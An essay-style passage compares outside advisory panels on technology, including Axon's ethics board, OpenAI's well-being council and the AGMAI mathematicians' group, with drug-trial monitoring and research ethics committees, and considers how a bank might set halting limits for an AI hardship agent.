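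In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on police cameras. It said the technology was not accurate enough and worked less well for some groups of people than for others. It also said that no police force should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic decision, a condition that would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell the feature at that time.

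Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had not reviewed. Within days nine board members announced their resignations, and Axon paused the project.

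Axon followed the board in 2019 and bypassed it in 2022, probably in part because following the advice meant giving up more the second time. In 2019 Axon gave up a feature it did not yet sell. In 2022 its chief executive, Rick Smith, believed the drones could save children's lives, and the public was demanding action. The rules about information and publishing were broadly the same both times, so they can't explain the difference. The resignations may still have had some effect, but politicians, civil liberties groups and others were objecting at the same time.

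The 2019 advice was not permanent either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon's cameras. Axon described this as early research and said the technology had improved, which addressed the board's objection about accuracy but not the one about democratic decisions. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press he was concerned that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert review.

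### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a mental health panel to advise on healthy interactions with AI, through regular check-ins and recurring meetings with the company's staff. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, the panel launched on 14 October 2025 with eight members, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and how people use computers. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named only six members, none from Stanford or Oxford, which had both been represented at the launch. OpenAI gave no reason on the page.

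Before the launch, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* said that the council would advise on products, research and policy, while the company would remain accountable for its choices. OpenAI also said that individual members had already helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents whose teenager might be in distress.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The council had first met the week before. The Decoder reports that the post surprised Altman's staff and that the feature, known as adult mode, would at first be limited to text.

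The council has not published its advice on adult mode, which is known only through The Wall Street Journal's reporting and other outlets' summaries of it. Briefly's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that all eight members warned against the feature. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the feature. Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* adds that one expert feared the company could create a "sexy suicide coach" for vulnerable people.

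These two objections call for different evidence. At one point, OpenAI's age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though many would never look for erotica. Engineers could reduce this number, and a psychologist would have to rely on them to report it honestly. The worry about dependence also concerns adults, so it would remain even if the age check never made a mistake.

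OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite the warnings. In early March 2026, it postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to focus on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems were also factors. The council may have contributed to those concerns, but no public document confirms this. The case is good evidence that a company can proceed for months against unanimous advice, but we can learn little from it about whether the advice eventually mattered.

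### Nine mathematicians and a request to stop

By September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced more than 100 mathematical results, and mathematicians were angry about how the company had announced earlier ones. OpenAI approached some of them about forming an advisory board. According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), they agreed with OpenAI to create an independent group instead and invited others to join.

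The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They know far more mathematics than most AI engineers, but they could not inspect the model. They are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives them technical and legal support. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that nothing they signed limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

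AGMAI received more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI announced that it was working with the group. AGMAI first asks AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, then sets out how they should publish results if they continue. OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October and describes what it did in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

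| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, saying the tests help it develop tools for science |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own page on GitHub, and said it was looking at alternatives |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had tried |
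| Have computers check the proofs as far as possible | Did so for many proofs, with more to follow |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results, with existing non-profits choosing what to fund | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, with details to come |

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group covers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Readers could not have calculated this rate from the successes alone, so the outside group's advice made the release more informative.

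OpenAI accepted much of the advice on how to publish but rejected the advice on whether to do the work. It had similarly taken its well-being council's suggestions about the wording of messages to parents while continuing with adult mode. Axon is the exception, since it agreed in 2019 when the board told it not to sell a feature. A company that wants its advisers to set limits, and not just improve wording, should consult them while the project is still easy to give up, whereas OpenAI already had most of its results when the mathematicians gave their advice.

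### Panels that can stop work

Medicine has long experience with outsiders who can end a valuable project. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor the company's staff know who is getting the drug and who a placebo. A separate monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group, so it has more information than the executives, whereas an AI company's advisers usually have less. Formally, the committee can usually only recommend stopping the trial, but a sponsor that kept giving people a drug its own monitors thought was killing them would have to explain its decision to regulators and doctors.

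In December 2006, Pfizer stopped its trial of the heart drug torcetrapib, which had about 15,000 patients, on the day it received an outside committee's recommendation to do so. Of the patients taking the drug, 82 had died, compared with 51 of those who were not. If the drug made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and it crossed a limit set before the trial. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days before the trial stopped.

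Committees write these limits in advance partly for a statistical reason. If researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time they look at the data, the overall risk rises to about 14% after five looks, so the limit has to be stricter when a committee plans to look often. Writing the limit early also makes it harder to move later, as with the bank's conditions for a launch.

The bank could set a limit of this kind for its hardship agent. Suppose experienced staff re-examine 100 proposed refusals a week, and 2% are usually wrong. If the bank halts the agent whenever they find five or more errors in a week, it has a nearly even chance of halting a normally working agent within 12 weeks. Raising the limit to seven reduces that chance to about 5%. If the true error rate rose to 8%, the bank would still have about a 70% chance of halting the agent in any given week. A statistician has to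 do this calculation, but the panel's debt counsellor can say whether an error rate of 8%, or even 4%, would be intolerable.

Halting also has drawbacks. Stopping a trial early for harm may mean abandoning a drug that would have helped some patients, and stopping early for benefit tends to overstate the drug's benefit. Monitoring committees therefore treat the limits as strong guidance and use judgement when results are close to them. Similarly, halting the bank's agent would leave borrowers waiting if too few employees remained to take over.

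Research ethics committees review studies on people before they start and can veto them. Under US rules for federally funded research, an institution's managers cannot approve a study that the committee has rejected. The committee needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution, though the same person can fill both roles. A non-scientist must be present when the full committee votes on a study.

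### What lay members change

The evidence on whether lay members improve these committees' decisions is thin. In 2003 Sengupta and Lo published interviews with 32 nonscientist or unaffiliated members of US committees. Many saw their main contribution as making consent forms understandable, and some had felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists. Lidz and colleagues, who observed committees at US medical centres for a 2012 paper, found that community members participated less in discussions than other members did.

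Consent forms that patients can understand are worth having, and researchers may write them more carefully when a lay member will read them. But interviews and observation don't establish whether lay members reduced harm to people in the studies. That would require comparing similar committees with and without lay members, which is hard where the law requires every committee to have them.

These findings suggest that a debt counsellor on a bank's panel may say very little as the only layperson among seven specialists. The chair could therefore appoint two laypeople, ask them to speak before the engineers, and give them a question they can answer well, such as what a family would understand from the agent's refusal letter.

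### How to design a panel

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the task into five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. They list options for each choice and discuss how these might affect the board's ability to reduce risk. A board can be strong in one area but very weak in another, for example if it has famous members but no staff.

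*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a 2026 proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, describes a review body designed to have as much influence as possible without a veto. Its seven members, mostly senior staff, would check contracts for military, police and similar uses against two standards: a person must control each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI to build profiles of people who aren't already under investigation. They would review sensitive contracts within ten business days, with one possible extension of ten more, and issue findings that executives could overrule.

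But they could not do so in complete secrecy. Each year the body would tell all staff who work on the company's AI how many times executives had overruled it. Anyone who wanted to change the body's structure would have to give those staff 30 days' notice and disclose its outstanding findings. The author wanted to prevent the company from quietly weakening the body, as the author believed it had done with its 2018 AI principles.

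Staff would learn little from a count of overrides, because an override on a minor contract would count the same as one on a targeting system. The body's deliberations would also be legally privileged. The author presents this as an advantage because people who sue the company could not demand them, but it means outsiders would see the record only when the company chose to show it. The author added some provisions to be bargained away, including the body's right to take its concerns to the parent company's board, even though that right would help greatly in getting bad news to directors.

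| Panel | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can publish | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, as it never met | A report on its discussions, as planned | None |
| Axon's board | Axon | Products under consideration | Its own reports | None |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | What staff present to it | No advice published so far | None |
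| AGMAI | Its own first members | What companies tell it, partly in confidence | All its recommendations | None |
| Proposed contract review body | The chief scientist | Contracts and legal analyses, before signing if sensitive | A yearly count of overrides, to AI staff | None, but it can delay |
| Drug trial's monitoring committee | Usually the trial's sponsor | Results hidden from the sponsor | Little until the trial ends | Recommends, and sponsors rarely refuse |
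| US research ethics committee | The research institution | The full plan of the study | Little | Full veto |

Who appoints outside advisers matters less than critics often assume. Sponsors usually appoint the committees that monitor clinical trials, yet these committees still stop trials because they see the data first and follow a rule everyone accepted in advance. AGMAI's members chose one another, but OpenAI still rejected their main request.

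What members of an oversight body can see depends partly on whether employees dare to tell them. In autumn 2026, shortly after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety teams, they addressed a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety groups. The letter gives one side of a dispute. According to the letter, the Mission Advisory Council shares responsibility for overseeing safety, but little else about that council is public. Its members could check whether employees are afraid to speak up by asking to meet safety staff without a manager in the room.

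Writers on ethics boards often want them to have a veto. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) repeat this call in *SCOR*, their proposal for governing AI across groups of companies, which they have not tried in practice. But advisers who can block any product and never answer for the results may refuse useful ones, and a company that fears this will appoint people it expects to agree. It is easier to defend a veto on a narrow question, such as whether the bank may restart an agent that crossed its limit for wrong refusals. Meta accepts something similar from its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up.

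Torkestani and Mansouri also suggest keeping minutes that explain why the organisation accepted or rejected each proposed change. These would cost the bank almost nothing, and after two years the directors could use them to see whether the panel had influenced anything beyond the wording of letters.

A handful of cases can't establish which design works best, because the companies differ in their products, their size and the pressure on them, and outsiders mostly hear about the panels that ran into trouble. The cases do show that advice without a veto can keep a product off the market for years, as it did at Axon, and that a company may continue its work even when panel members unanimously oppose it.

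### Lending respectability

Companies tend to announce panels when they need public trust. In April 2025 OpenAI named advisers to a commission on its non-profit while it was trying to end the non-profit's control of its business. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company needed to strengthen support for the change. The advisers included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a doctor and former foundation head who later joined the well-being council.

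In July, the commission's report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), urged OpenAI to protect the non-profit's independence. It also said the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). The report was plainly not promotional, but its advice on the main question came after OpenAI had announced in May that the non-profit would keep control.

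The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was the most blunt in accusing OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central position. Its statement on the October release also urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) records that OpenAI had announced on X that it had "drawn on their advice". OpenAI's longer statement defended testing its internal models on mathematics but did not mention that AGMAI had asked it to stop.

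Hairer had warned before the group gave any advice that AI companies could ignore it and would try to use it to their advantage. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refused to say how a company should behave would find it hard to complain about its behaviour later, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. In a comment under his post, the mathematician Jerome Buzzi replied that if AI companies had cared about scholarly standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them.

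Buzzi has a point about OpenAI's motives, but an employee who taught OpenAI those standards could not have published a list of what it then failed to do. AGMAI put its request to stop in the opening paragraph of a public document, so TechSpot could report the next week that OpenAI had not accepted it. The well-being council had no such document, and the public learned of its opposition only through a newspaper. Anyone the bank invites onto a panel could therefore ask, before agreeing, for the right to publish any advice the bank rejects.
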